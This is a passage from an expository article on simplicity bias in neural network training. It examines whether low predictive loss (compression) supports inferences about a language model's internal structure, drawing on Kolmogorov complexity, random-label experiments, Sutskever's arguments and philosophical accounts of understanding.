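# Simplicity bias in neural network training and the inference from compression to internal structure

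## Compression, complexity and inductive bias in learning systems

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning system to settle on a simple solution when many different solutions fit its training data equally well. It is important to an argument about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These networks predict text very well. The argument is that predicting text well amounts to compressing it, and that nothing could compress human writing that far without containing some model of the world it describes. The last step needs further support, because a large store of memorised passages and narrow rules of thumb can also predict well. Inferring internal structure from good compression therefore also requires assuming that training selects simple solutions and that the simple solutions are the structured ones. Internal structure here means parts of the network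 whose relations mirror the relations in the domain, and which the network uses to produce its outputs. "Compression" and "simple" each have more than one exact meaning in this context.

### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a function that uses arithmetic to turn an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output. It consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the answer. The architecture specifies how the units are connected, and the weights determine which function a network with that architecture computes.

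Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. The training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent. Practical versions estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

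For a language model the training data are text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network reads the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability $p$, the loss at that position is $-\log_2 p$. Over a text of $n$ tokens the total is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and training lowers the average of this quantity. A certain and correct prediction costs 0, a probability of one half costs 1, and a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10.

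### The loss as a code length

Those values are also code lengths in bits. Suppose a sender encodes outcomes as strings of zeros and ones, and no codeword is the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where each one ends. A codeword of $\ell$ bits uses up a share $2^{-\ell}$, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. The average codeword is shortest when each outcome's share equals its probability. An outcome with probability $p$ therefore gets $-\log_2 p$ bits, for example 3 bits when $p = 1/8$.

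The ideal code length for a symbol, $-\log_2$ of its probability, is usually not a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, handles this by coding a whole sequence at once. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Language Modeling Is Compression* with the string "AIXI". The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0 to 0.45. The model then gives "I" a probability of 0.6, so the interval shrinks to 60% of that width, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last symbol, the interval's width is the product of all the probabilities, and the sender transmits a short binary number that lies inside it. This number takes about $-\log_2$ of the width in bits, which is the sum of the symbols' ideal code lengths, plus a bit or two for the entire sequence. A receiver with the same model repeats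 the narrowing to recover the text exactly.

The summed loss of a language model on a text is, almost to the bit, the size of the file to which the model could compress that text. Delétang and colleagues compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia in this way. The standard program gzip shrank the file to 32.3% of its size, while Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, shrank it to 8.3%. On random data, Chinchilla's output was 100.8% of the size of the input, because there was no pattern to use.

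However, the receiver needs a copy of Chinchilla to decompress the data. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 billion bytes, while the compression saves less than one billion. When Delétang and colleagues counted the model as part of the message, the compressed size rose from 8.3% to 14,008% of the original.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the two-part code

Kolmogorov complexity, which dates to the 1960s, counts the length of the model as well as the data encoded with it. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(X)$ of an object $X$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $X$. A string of a million zeros has a very small complexity because a one-line program can print it. A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence itself. The choice of programming language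 changes $K(X)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $X$, which is negligible for long strings but not for short ones. $K$ cannot be computed in general, because a search through shorter programs would include some that never stop, and no general method can distinguish these from slow ones. However, the length of any program that prints $X$ is an upper bound on $K(X)$, and practical compressors provide such bounds.

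One way to find such a bound is a two-part code. The sender first describes a model $M$ and then describes whatever the model fails to predict in the data $D$. The total length is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where the second term is the sum of $-\log_2 p$ costs from above. The minimum description length principle tells a learner to choose the model with the smallest total. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, read the training of a language model in this way, with the network as the first part and the text, coded by the network, as the second.

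Sending 1,000 yes/no labels uncompressed takes 1,000 bits. If a rule that takes 100 bits to write down predicts 95% of them correctly, the sender can transmit the rule and then code each label by assigning probability 0.95 to the rule's answer. Each of the 950 correct predictions then takes $-\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.074$ bits and each of the 50 exceptions takes $-\log_2 0.05 \approx 4.32$ bits, for a total of about 286 bits, or 0.286 per label. Including the rule, the total is about 386 bits. A table that lists all the labels predicts them perfectly, so the labels need no further bits, but the table itself takes 1,000 bits.

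The best model depends on how much data there is. A more elaborate rule that takes 400 bits to describe and is right 99% of the time would need 481 bits in total for the same labels, more than the cruder rule. On 10,000 labels it would need about 1,208 bits, compared with 2,964 for the cruder rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the total is a fixed number of bits for the model plus a number of bits for each example, so the second part grows with the data.

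The weak point of the scheme is the first term, $L(M)$. The model's own probabilities determine $L(D \mid M)$, but $L(M)$ depends on the code chosen for models, and a code that gives one model a short codeword must give others long ones. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* treats the choice of this code as the main problem with the simple version of the method.

### Why fit does not settle what a network learns

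Gradient descent on the usual loss minimizes only $L(D \mid M)$. The loss does not include the model's description length, apart from mild penalties that practitioners sometimes add, so a network that has learned a rule can have the same loss as one that has memorized a table of labels. Suppose a network has fitted all 1,000 binary labels perfectly and is then given ten new cases. There are 1,024 ways to label those ten, and all are consistent with a perfect score on the first thousand.

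For a long time the standard answer was that the model class, the set of functions an architecture can compute, is too limited to contain most of these possibilities. Classical learning theory proves that if the class is small enough relative to the amount of data, good performance in training carries over to new cases. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged that answer with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

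Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, with all explicit penalties on complexity switched off. It reached 100% training accuracy on both the real labels and random ones. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the real labels and 9.78%, which is chance, after training on the random ones. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ inputs with $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is roughly 103,000 weights, far fewer than the networks in the experiment had.

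Architecture, size and training method were the same in both runs, so none of them alone can explain the good performance on real labels. The networks could have memorised the real labels, as they must have done with the random ones, but they learned something that carried over to new images.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one solution over others that fit equally well. It can be a hard restriction, as when the architecture cannot express certain functions, or a preference among the functions it can express. Such a preference can arise even when nobody designs it. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 1) and answer 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 5. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights by equal amounts, so it ends at (1, 1), the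 solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues described this effect in linear models as a form of implicit regularisation, though they did not claim that it explains deep networks. The solution (1, 1) is not necessarily the simplest, since (2, 0) ignores one input entirely and different measures of simplicity can disagree.

A decade later, hardly anyone disputes the experiment, and the argument is over how much of a puzzle it leaves. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that it never called for new theory. Older results already bound the error of a single function $h$ on new cases by its training error plus

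$$\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $K(h)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$ given the architecture. The size of the model class does not appear. The bound does separate the two runs. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so any function that reproduces them has at least roughly that complexity, and the square root comes out above 1: no guarantee at all. A function that fitted the real labels with a description of 10,000 bits would have a guaranteed error of about 26% or less.

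Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that Wilson's argument relocates the puzzle. Such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem, not a theorem. The three authors also argue that the simplicity of an individual function is defined only relative to an encoding, whereas the classical theorems concern whole classes of functions and avoid this weakness. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Wilson's bound is sound and explains why a short function that fits will generalise, but not why gradient descent should return one when a lookup table would fit the data equally well. Wilson's answer to that rests on evidence that networks tend towards low complexity, so the question becomes empirical.

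### Three claims about compression and simplicity

People who call a network "compressed" or "simple" may mean any of three things.

**The data are compressed.** This means that the data take few bits to describe given the network, so the loss is low. Chinchilla's 8.3% is a claim of this kind. Low loss alone does not show how the network achieves it. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so part of the saving may come from stored passages. The random-label networks are the extreme case. Their data term is close to zero, but there is no overall compression because the weights store the labels. A code can also save space merely by abbreviating, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) illustrate in *Why We Care About Understanding* by contrasting Kepler's laws of planetary motion with a stenographer's shorthand for the same observations.

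The claim that a model is small concerns the description length of its weights. File size is only an upper bound on this length, often a very loose one. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compared ways of encoding the CIFAR-10 labels, which take 166,000 bits uncompressed. A two-part code with 32 bits per weight needed more than 428 million bits. They then used a prequential code, in which the sender and receiver share the training procedure but not the weights. The sender trains the network on the labels sent so far and uses its predictions to encode the next block, and the receiver repeats the same training. This reduced the total to 45,300 bits, for a network that was 93.3% accurate on new images. The weights are never sent, but the receiver ends up with a copy of them, so the transmitted bits must somehow contain their description. In *Does Compression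 Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make this precise for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They prove that the average excess of the prequential code over the final network's own code length is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, that excess tracked the gap between training and test error with correlations above 0.9.

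**The learned function is simple.** This claim is about the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of which weights produce it. A network with 70 billion zero weights computes a constant. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A short description of the weights gives a short description of the function, because one can add the architecture and run the network. But a simple function may be computed by weights that nobody knows how to describe briefly.

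A model with low loss need not be small or compute a simple function, and training directly optimises the loss but not size or simplicity.

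## How compression is used to infer internal structure, and where simplicity bias enters

The idea that compression shows understanding is older than language models. Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the mathematical theory of program length, gave it the slogan "comprehension is compression". In *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005), he treats a scientific theory as a computer program that outputs the known facts. He starts from Leibniz's 1686 remark that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even random ones. Similarly, any finite set of facts has a program of the same length that prints them without computing anything. Such a program always exists, so finding one explains nothing. A theory succeeds only to the extent that it is shorter than the facts, and in *The Halting Probability Omega* Chaitin writes that the best theory is the smallest program that calculates the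 data.

Chaitin's measure includes the length of the theory, so a stored list of facts does not count as compression. The theory is also a program that anyone can read, so he never has to infer its contents. By contrast, a language model's loss leaves out the size of its weights, and nobody can read its "theory" directly from them.

Daniel Wilkenfeld brought the idea into the philosophical debate about understanding in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). As Queloz and Beckmann summarise his view, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation of it, and a process for using that representation, which together generate useful information from a shorter description. Someone who can work out the date of an eclipse from a few rules would understand more than someone who looks it up in a long table. To apply this condition, an observer has to know something about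 the person's representation, and a record of good predictions does not provide that knowledge. A later paper, *Compressing Graphs*, combines compressibility with the requirement that the content of understanding be a graph, a set of items with connections between them.

### Sutskever on prediction and the reality behind text

The best-known version of the claim about language models comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In March 2023, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a system trained to imitate people could ever surpass them. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People write what they write because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, he argued, and a system has to capture these causes to compress the statistics of text. He inferred that a good enough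 predictor could extrapolate to a person wiser than anyone in the data. Queloz and Beckmann recount another of his examples, in which predicting the culprit in a detective story takes some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot.

Sutskever gave a more technical version in August 2023 at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, in a talk that The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reported and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. He wanted to explain why training on unlabelled data should help with a different task. Suppose that $X$ is a large file of unlabelled data, $Y$ is the data for the task, and $C$ gives the compressed size of a file. A good compressor that receives both files together will use patterns in $X$ to shorten $Y$, so

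$$C(X,Y) \le C(X) + C(Y)$$

up to a small constant. The gap between the two sides measures the structure that the files share and that the compressor found. The ideal compressor would be the one that always finds the shortest program. No practical compressor can beat it by more than the length of its own code, because the ideal one could simply run that code. Nobody can compute this ideal, so Sutskever offered a substitute. A large network can carry out small programs, and stochastic gradient descent searches among its weights. Training is then a search over programs, a miniature version of the ideal compressor, and larger networks come closer to it.

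Calling gradient descent a miniature ideal compressor assumes that it favours short programs, and this is where simplicity bias enters. The ideal compressor returns the shortest program by definition, whereas gradient descent minimises only the loss. Sutskever acknowledged in the talk that the full compressed size of a dataset includes the bits needed to encode the parameters. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* records a listener's point about another difference, that the order of the data affects what a network learns but not Kolmogorov complexity.

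The evidence in the talk was a 2020 experiment in which OpenAI trained networks of the same type as its language models to predict images one pixel at a time, without labels. It then fitted a linear classifier to the output of an internal layer, to test whether that layer carried information about what the images showed. Better pixel prediction went with better classification, which supports the claim that the two tasks share structure. But Sutskever said that his theory does not explain why a linear classifier should be enough to extract the categories. So even on his account, good compression does not determine how a network arranges what it has learned.

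Two years later, Sutskever told Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This was an interview remark, not a measurement, and he did not present it as a retraction. But those models predicted text better than the ones he had discussed in 2023, so the remark is in tension with the view that good prediction by itself brings an understanding of the reality behind the text.

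### The inference in numbered steps

Written out in full, the compression-to-structure inference runs as follows.

1. The network predicts text well, so its loss is low.
2. A low loss amounts to a short code for the text.
3. A short code for the text has to exploit regularities in it.
4. The regularities in text come from the things it describes and from the people who wrote it.
5. So the network exploits regularities that come from the world and from people.
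6. Among the networks that would predict the text equally well, training selects simple ones, and the simple ones compute the relations that produced the text.
7. So the network has internal structure that matches the source of the text.

Step 6 is the simplicity premise, and Sutskever's short statements of the argument go from step 5 to step 7 without it. Step 2 is a theorem. Step 3 holds if the code's length includes the model. Otherwise a model can also give a short code by storing the data, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' random labels. Step 4 is true of many regularities, though others come from spelling, grammar and the conventions of particular kinds of document.

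Even if the first five steps all hold, the conclusion does not follow, because a network can exploit a regularity without representing its cause. For example, the Moon is the main cause of the pattern in a harbour's log of high tide times, but a predictor can compress the log very well without representing the Moon, using only the rule that each high tide comes about 12 hours and 25 minutes after the last.

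### Zip files and shorthand

A zip program is the usual example of compression without understanding. It replaces repeated strings with references to earlier occurrences and gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. Both methods would work just as well on an encyclopaedia of an invented world.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that a standard file compressor does not understand the text, but they argue that its compression still has something to do with structure. Delétang and colleagues turned such a compressor into a generator by treating continuations that compress well as more probable. The output was noisy because the compressor captures only shallow patterns, such as which strings recur and which symbols are common, but those patterns are really in the files.

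Their other case is a stenographer who compresses Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions. Kepler's three laws, together with a few numbers for each orbit, yield the catalogue's positions to a good approximation, as well as positions Brahe never observed. The stenographer instead abbreviates recurring terms until the catalogue fits into a much thinner book. This also takes some skill with patterns, and the method would work on any other text in the same notation, but it doesn't help predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous", meaning that very different structures can compress the same data. In their view, compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure, but that structure may belong to the planets or to the notation used to record them. Similarly, a language model's compression may reflect relations in the world or relations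 among words.

They do not regard the structure of a notation as always shallow. A model that only counts how often one word follows another captures superficial regularities of a corpus, while a model of English grammar captures something much deeper, even though grammar is still a fact about language. Their example from logic is the Sheffer stroke, an operator written $A \uparrow B$ and meaning "not both A and B". It is enough to define all the usual connectives. A dictionary with one operator is as short as possible, but "A or B" becomes $(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$, so everyday reasoning gets longer. In the two-part code, the model shrinks and the data term grows, but the reduction is still a discovery for someone who studies logic itself.

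If a catalogue of planetary positions is long enough, Kepler's laws plus the residual errors take fewer bits than any shorthand, so a learner that minimised total code length would find the laws. With only a few nights of observations, the shorthand might be shorter. The shortest code for a real astronomical book would use both, the laws for the positions and abbreviations for the surrounding prose. Even a learner with a perfect preference for short total codes would therefore learn a mixture that depends on the data.

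Queloz and Beckmann also doubt that training works as Kepler did. They describe the formation of human understanding as minimising

$$L(D_{\text{future}} \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$$

where $D_{\text{future}}$ is data still to come and $\lambda$ says how heavily the length of the model counts. People have reasons to keep $L(M)$ small: their memories are limited, they have to show others that they understand, and they have to teach. A system trained for predictive accuracy alone has none of these reasons, so Queloz and Beckmann expect what they call opaque understanding, high predictive power in a form too complex to communicate. If they are right, Kepler is a poor model for what happens in a network. Their argument, though, concerns pressures that come from memory and society. Gradient descent might have a preference of its own that acts like a positive $\lambda$, and only experiments can establish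 whether it does.

### Freeborn's conditions for systematic understanding

The philosopher David Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives compression a more limited role. He holds that it is necessary but not sufficient for what he calls systematic understanding. A system understands a property of some target, on his definition, insofar as it meets four conditions:

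- It contains a part that serves as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- That model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model to the target. In a language model, these include the rules that turn text into tokens and output scores into predictions.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

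He gives the example of a physics student who wants to know how many atoms in a radioactive sample remain after a given time. She uses the equation $dN/dt = -\lambda N$, where $N$ is the number left and $\lambda$ here is the decay rate, which she takes from published tables. The bridge principles identify $t$ with time on the laboratory clock and $N$ with the expected number of atoms. The equation leaves out the randomness of individual decays, but the relation between its variables holds, on average, in the sample. She also derives her predictions from that relation, which she could not do with a lookup table of past counts.

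The last condition is close to requiring that a network actually use its internal structure. Freeborn points out that a researcher who trains a separate program to extract some quantity from a network's internal states may find evidence that the information is there, but this does not make the quantity part of the network's own competence. The pixel experiment in Sutskever's talk is an example, since the researchers added the classifier themselves.

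Compression is necessary on this account because a system that merely lists its data has no model apart from the list. It is not sufficient, because a system can also compress by using shortcuts. An image classifier can compress its training labels by relying on the texture or background of the photographs, if these happen to correlate with the right answer. Freeborn says that such a system compresses noise and not signal. Queloz and Beckmann's vocabulary seems more apt here, because a link between cows and grass is a real regularity in a collection of photographs, and is noise only for someone who wants to recognise cows elsewhere. Freeborn half concedes this when he says that which variations should leave the answer unchanged depends on one's interests. On either description, the link between steps 5 and 7 fails.

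Freeborn thinks trained networks often meet his conditions in limited respects, though in a form he calls fractured. He leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise two questions that need different evidence: whether a model systematically understands the language, and whether that gives it any understanding of the world.

### A network too small to store its data

Some defenders of the inference try to reach its conclusion without a premise about what training prefers. One argument is that the training text is much larger than the network. Suppose a network with Chinchilla's 140 billion bytes of weights trains on five trillion bytes of text. Gzip would reduce the text to about 1.6 trillion bytes, still more than ten times the size of the network. On this argument, the network cannot hold a copy, so it must have found something shorter.

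This rules out a complete memorised table, but the weights could still hold 1.4 billion separate facts, phrases and narrow rules at 100 bytes each, and such a collection might predict very well. Language models do store some text verbatim, since researchers have extracted training passages from them, although Freeborn judges this very rare relative to the models' overall behaviour.

Sutskever sketched an exact form of the argument from size in his talk. Weights that take up $B$ bits can be set in at most $2^B$ ways, so the network can compute at most $2^B$ functions. The bound that Wilson uses then covers all of these functions at once, with the file size $B$ in place of $K(h)$. With high probability, the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on $n$ training cases by no more than about $\sqrt{B\ln 2/(2n)}$. In the example, $B$ is about 1.12 trillion bits and, at four bytes to a token,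 $n$ is about 1.25 trillion. The square root is about 0.56, so the error rate on new tokens could be 56 percentage points higher than on the training text without violating the bound. A network can therefore be too small to store its training text but still far too large for a useful guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the training cases are independent draws, which successive words in a document are not. And as Sutskever stressed, it applies only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. The bound therefore doesn't cover changed conditions, where a shortcut and a general rule give different answers.

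A limit on a network's size is an inductive bias because it puts a hard restriction on what the network can compute. It caps the model's description length but does not favour any model below the cap over another. It also fits badly with Sutskever's view that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor, because a larger network has a looser cap for the same amount of data.

### Success on new cases

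A second argument starts from performance. There are $10^{20}$ ways to choose two numbers of up to ten digits, and no network could store all the sums. If a network adds pairs that were not in its training data, it must be computing the answers.

Testing can support much of this without appealing to simplicity. If a network gets all of 1,000 randomly drawn pairs right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate over all the pairs is below about 0.3%. This bound follows from random sampling alone, however the network works inside. It rules out the explanation that the network succeeds by using a table of training cases.

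This test does not distinguish a general rule from a collection of heuristics. Thousands of rules, each correct for numbers of a certain kind, could also pass it. Freeborn proposes detecting memorisation by checking whether a model's description grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The collection would resemble a general rule on this measure too, because a fixed set of rules stays the same length however many sums the network sees.

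A network can also succeed on new inputs without learning the underlying rule. Freeborn describes a 2018 experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small network to output whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network handled nearby unseen even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Researchers have since disputed what counts as going beyond the training data. Balestriero and colleagues, in 2021 work that Freeborn also reviews, define it geometrically, as leaving the region that the training examples enclose. With more than about 100 input dimensions, nearly every new example does so. François Chollet had suggested a different criterion, based on the idea that natural images and sentences occupy only a thin, structured part of the space of possible inputs. A network may do well by filling in gaps along that part. Freeborn thinks both descriptions are probably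 right, in which case most success on new inputs is compatible with a merely local fit.

A better test changes things that ought not to matter. Freeborn writes it as

$$\hat p(S,\omega) \approx \hat p(S,\pi(\omega))$$

where $\hat p(S,\omega)$ is the answer that system $S$ gives for situation $\omega$, and $\pi$ is any change that leaves the right answer as it was, such as a different background in a photograph or different names in a logic puzzle. A shortcut fails if the tester thinks of the change that exposes it. Passing shows stability across the changes that someone tried.

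An observer who concludes from all this that the network applies one rule has to prefer an explanation with one rule over an explanation with many. The observer's preference is reasonable, but it supports a conclusion about the network only if training is also biased towards simpler solutions, which is the simplicity premise. Success on new cases does show that the network has some inductive bias that suits the task, because the training data alone would have allowed wrong answers, but it doesn't show that this is a bias towards simplicity.

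### A loss so low that only one solution remains

Sutskever's detective story suggests a third argument. Rules of thumb may give decent predictions, but gaining the last few bits of compression requires modelling what actually happened. On this view, only one solution can reach a low enough loss.

There is a theorem close to this. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the next token in each context and $q$ the network's. The average loss over text from the source is

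$$H(p) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy, is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, and the expectation runs over contexts. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ equals $p$ in every context that can occur. At the minimum, therefore, all networks give the same outputs, and no shortcut that ever leads to a wrong probability survives.

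The theorem determines a network's outputs at the minimum but not how the network computes them. An enormous table of correct probabilities would also reach the minimum. Queloz and Beckmann similarly note that two students can have the same record but differ in how their knowledge is connected, which is why examiners set unfamiliar problems. But only problems that the source can never produce could distinguish two networks at the exact minimum.

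Real networks also stop short of the minimum loss, and average loss hides rare failures. Suppose a certain kind of reasoning matters for one token in a million, and a network without it has 10 extra bits of loss on each such token. Its average loss rises by 0.00001 bits per token. Two networks whose losses differ by so little could differ completely on the cases of most interest, and the training signal separating them is correspondingly weak.

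The minimum is different again on a fixed training text. A network that has stored the text can bring its loss close to zero, well below the entropy of the source, so pushing the training loss down indefinitely leads to the memorised table. The table is ruled out only if its own length counts. One can add that length and look for the shortest total description, as Chaitin would, but this puts simplicity into the definition of the solution and doesn't explain why gradient descent should find it. Nor could anyone check that it had. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) point out that one can never end a search for patterns by declaring a file as small as it can get, for the same reason that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Chaitin proved a related limit: showing that a particular program of $N$ bits is the shortest for its output takes a theory of roughly $N$ bits, so for a program near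 the size of a language model, the theory would be about as large as the model.

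## Which functions networks with random weights compute

The simplicity premise is about what training selects, but much of the evidence for it comes from untrained networks. Training adjusts weights, but success on new cases depends on the function the weights compute, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. If simple functions have far more settings than complex ones, a search through the weights will tend to find a simple function, even if the search procedure doesn't itself favor simple functions. Researchers can test whether they do by drawing weights at random and recording which functions come up.

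### The map from weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting $\theta$ of the weights to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with them. Suppose the weights come from some distribution $P_{\text{par}}$, usually a bell curve like the one that supplies the starting weights in training. The chance that random weights compute a given function $f$ is

$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\,P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\,d\theta$$

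where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the weights compute $f$ and 0 if they do not. $P(f)$ is therefore the share of weight space that $f$ occupies.

Even a single unit with random weights computes some functions more often than others. Suppose the unit outputs 1 if $ax_1 + bx_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise, where $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. The inputs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) can be labelled in eight ways. Both weights are positive a quarter of the time, and then all three inputs get a 1. Both are negative another quarter of the time, and then all three get a 0. If the signs differ, the label of (1, 1) depends on which weight is larger in size, and this gives four more labellings with probability 1/8 each. The last two, in which (1, 1) gets a label that neither of the other inputs has, never occur. Before any training, each constant function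 is therefore twice as likely as any of the four non-constant functions the unit can compute.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did the same with a network that had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Seven yes/no inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) functions. The network could express almost all of them. If they were equally likely, a hundred million draws would almost certainly all be different.

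Some functions came up repeatedly. In samples of up to ten billion draws, the function in $r$-th place had a probability close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of $2^{128}$, the number of functions. On this curve the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues extended the curve to all the functions and estimated that $P(f)$ spans 39 orders of magnitude. At most ten of these can be observed directly in a sample of ten billion, and the others are extrapolated.

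### Why common functions should be simple

The theory behind the result concerns a computer that reads coin flips as its program, where no valid program is the beginning of another. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. An output $x$ therefore appears with probability $P(x)$ of at least $2^{-K(x)}$, because its shortest program, which has $K(x)$ bits, contributes that much alone. Leonid Levin's coding theorem, proved in the 1970s, limits $P(x)$ to a constant multiple of this bound, so $P(x) \approx 2^{-K(x)}$.

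A network is not a general-purpose computer, and its weights are not a program in this sense. Dingle, Camargo and Louis therefore derived a weaker result in 2018 for any computable map $g$ from inputs to outputs. Someone who knows $g$ and the number of inputs, $2^n$, can run through all of them, count how often each output appears and give each output a codeword of about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits. The map, the number $n$ and the codeword together make a description of $x$, so

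$$K(x) \le K(g) + K(n) - \log_2 P(x) + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant. An output with a high probability must therefore have a short description, unless the map itself is complicated. Rearranging, and replacing $K$ with a computable approximation $\tilde K$, gives the bound for networks:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$, and in practice researchers fit them to the data.

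Valle Pérez and colleagues list the conditions for the bound. The map must be simple compared with its typical outputs, because a complicated map could have a complicated output built in and produce it often. There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have more inputs than others, and the number of outputs must also be large. The map must be nonlinear, since linear maps show no bias. It must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of $\pi$, which short programs can generate but which score as complex on every practical measure. Neural networks seem to meet these conditions. The instructions for running a network on every input grow only slowly with the number $n$ of input bits, while a typical function of $n$ bits takes $2^n$ bits to write down.

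However, the simplicity condition holds only for large $n$. A function of seven input bits can be listed in full in 128 bits, and the instructions for running a network are longer than that in any ordinary programming language. The inequality therefore puts no limit on any function's probability. The theory gave a reason to look for the bias found in the 7-bit experiment, but does not guarantee it.

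The bound is also only an upper limit on probability, so it implies that complex functions must be rare but not that simple ones must be common. Many maps have simple outputs with very low probabilities. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that the further such an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. The bound does not show that a given map has any simplicity bias, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that there is still no full account of which systems have one.

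### Lempel-Ziv complexity

To test the bound, Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity for $\tilde K$, a measure related to the compression methods behind zip files. They listed the 128 inputs in numerical order, wrote the outputs as a string and split the string into words, each the shortest stretch that had not occurred earlier. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times $\log_2 128 = 7$. A constant function gets the value 7 by definition. The function that copies the last input bit gives 010101…, which splits into three words in either direction, so its complexity is 21. A string of coin flips splits into many more words. Every function with a high probability in the sample had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and several other complexity measures gave similar patterns.

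Lempel-Ziv complexity can miss regularities. Listing the inputs in a scrambled order would make the last-bit function look random, though the function would be the same. The networks also did better than chance on some functions that had the maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity but were not random. Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded that the networks are biased toward a finer kind of simplicity than this measure captures.

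### Weakening the bias on purpose

A bias towards simple functions in untrained networks could exist alongside good generalisation without causing it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, criticised the earlier work on this ground, since it had found no way to change the bias substantially. They changed it by varying $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation of the normal distribution from which they drew the weights, from 1 to 8. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and used tanh, a smooth function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. They estimated the distribution of functions on 7-bit inputs from $10^8$ random settings of the weights.

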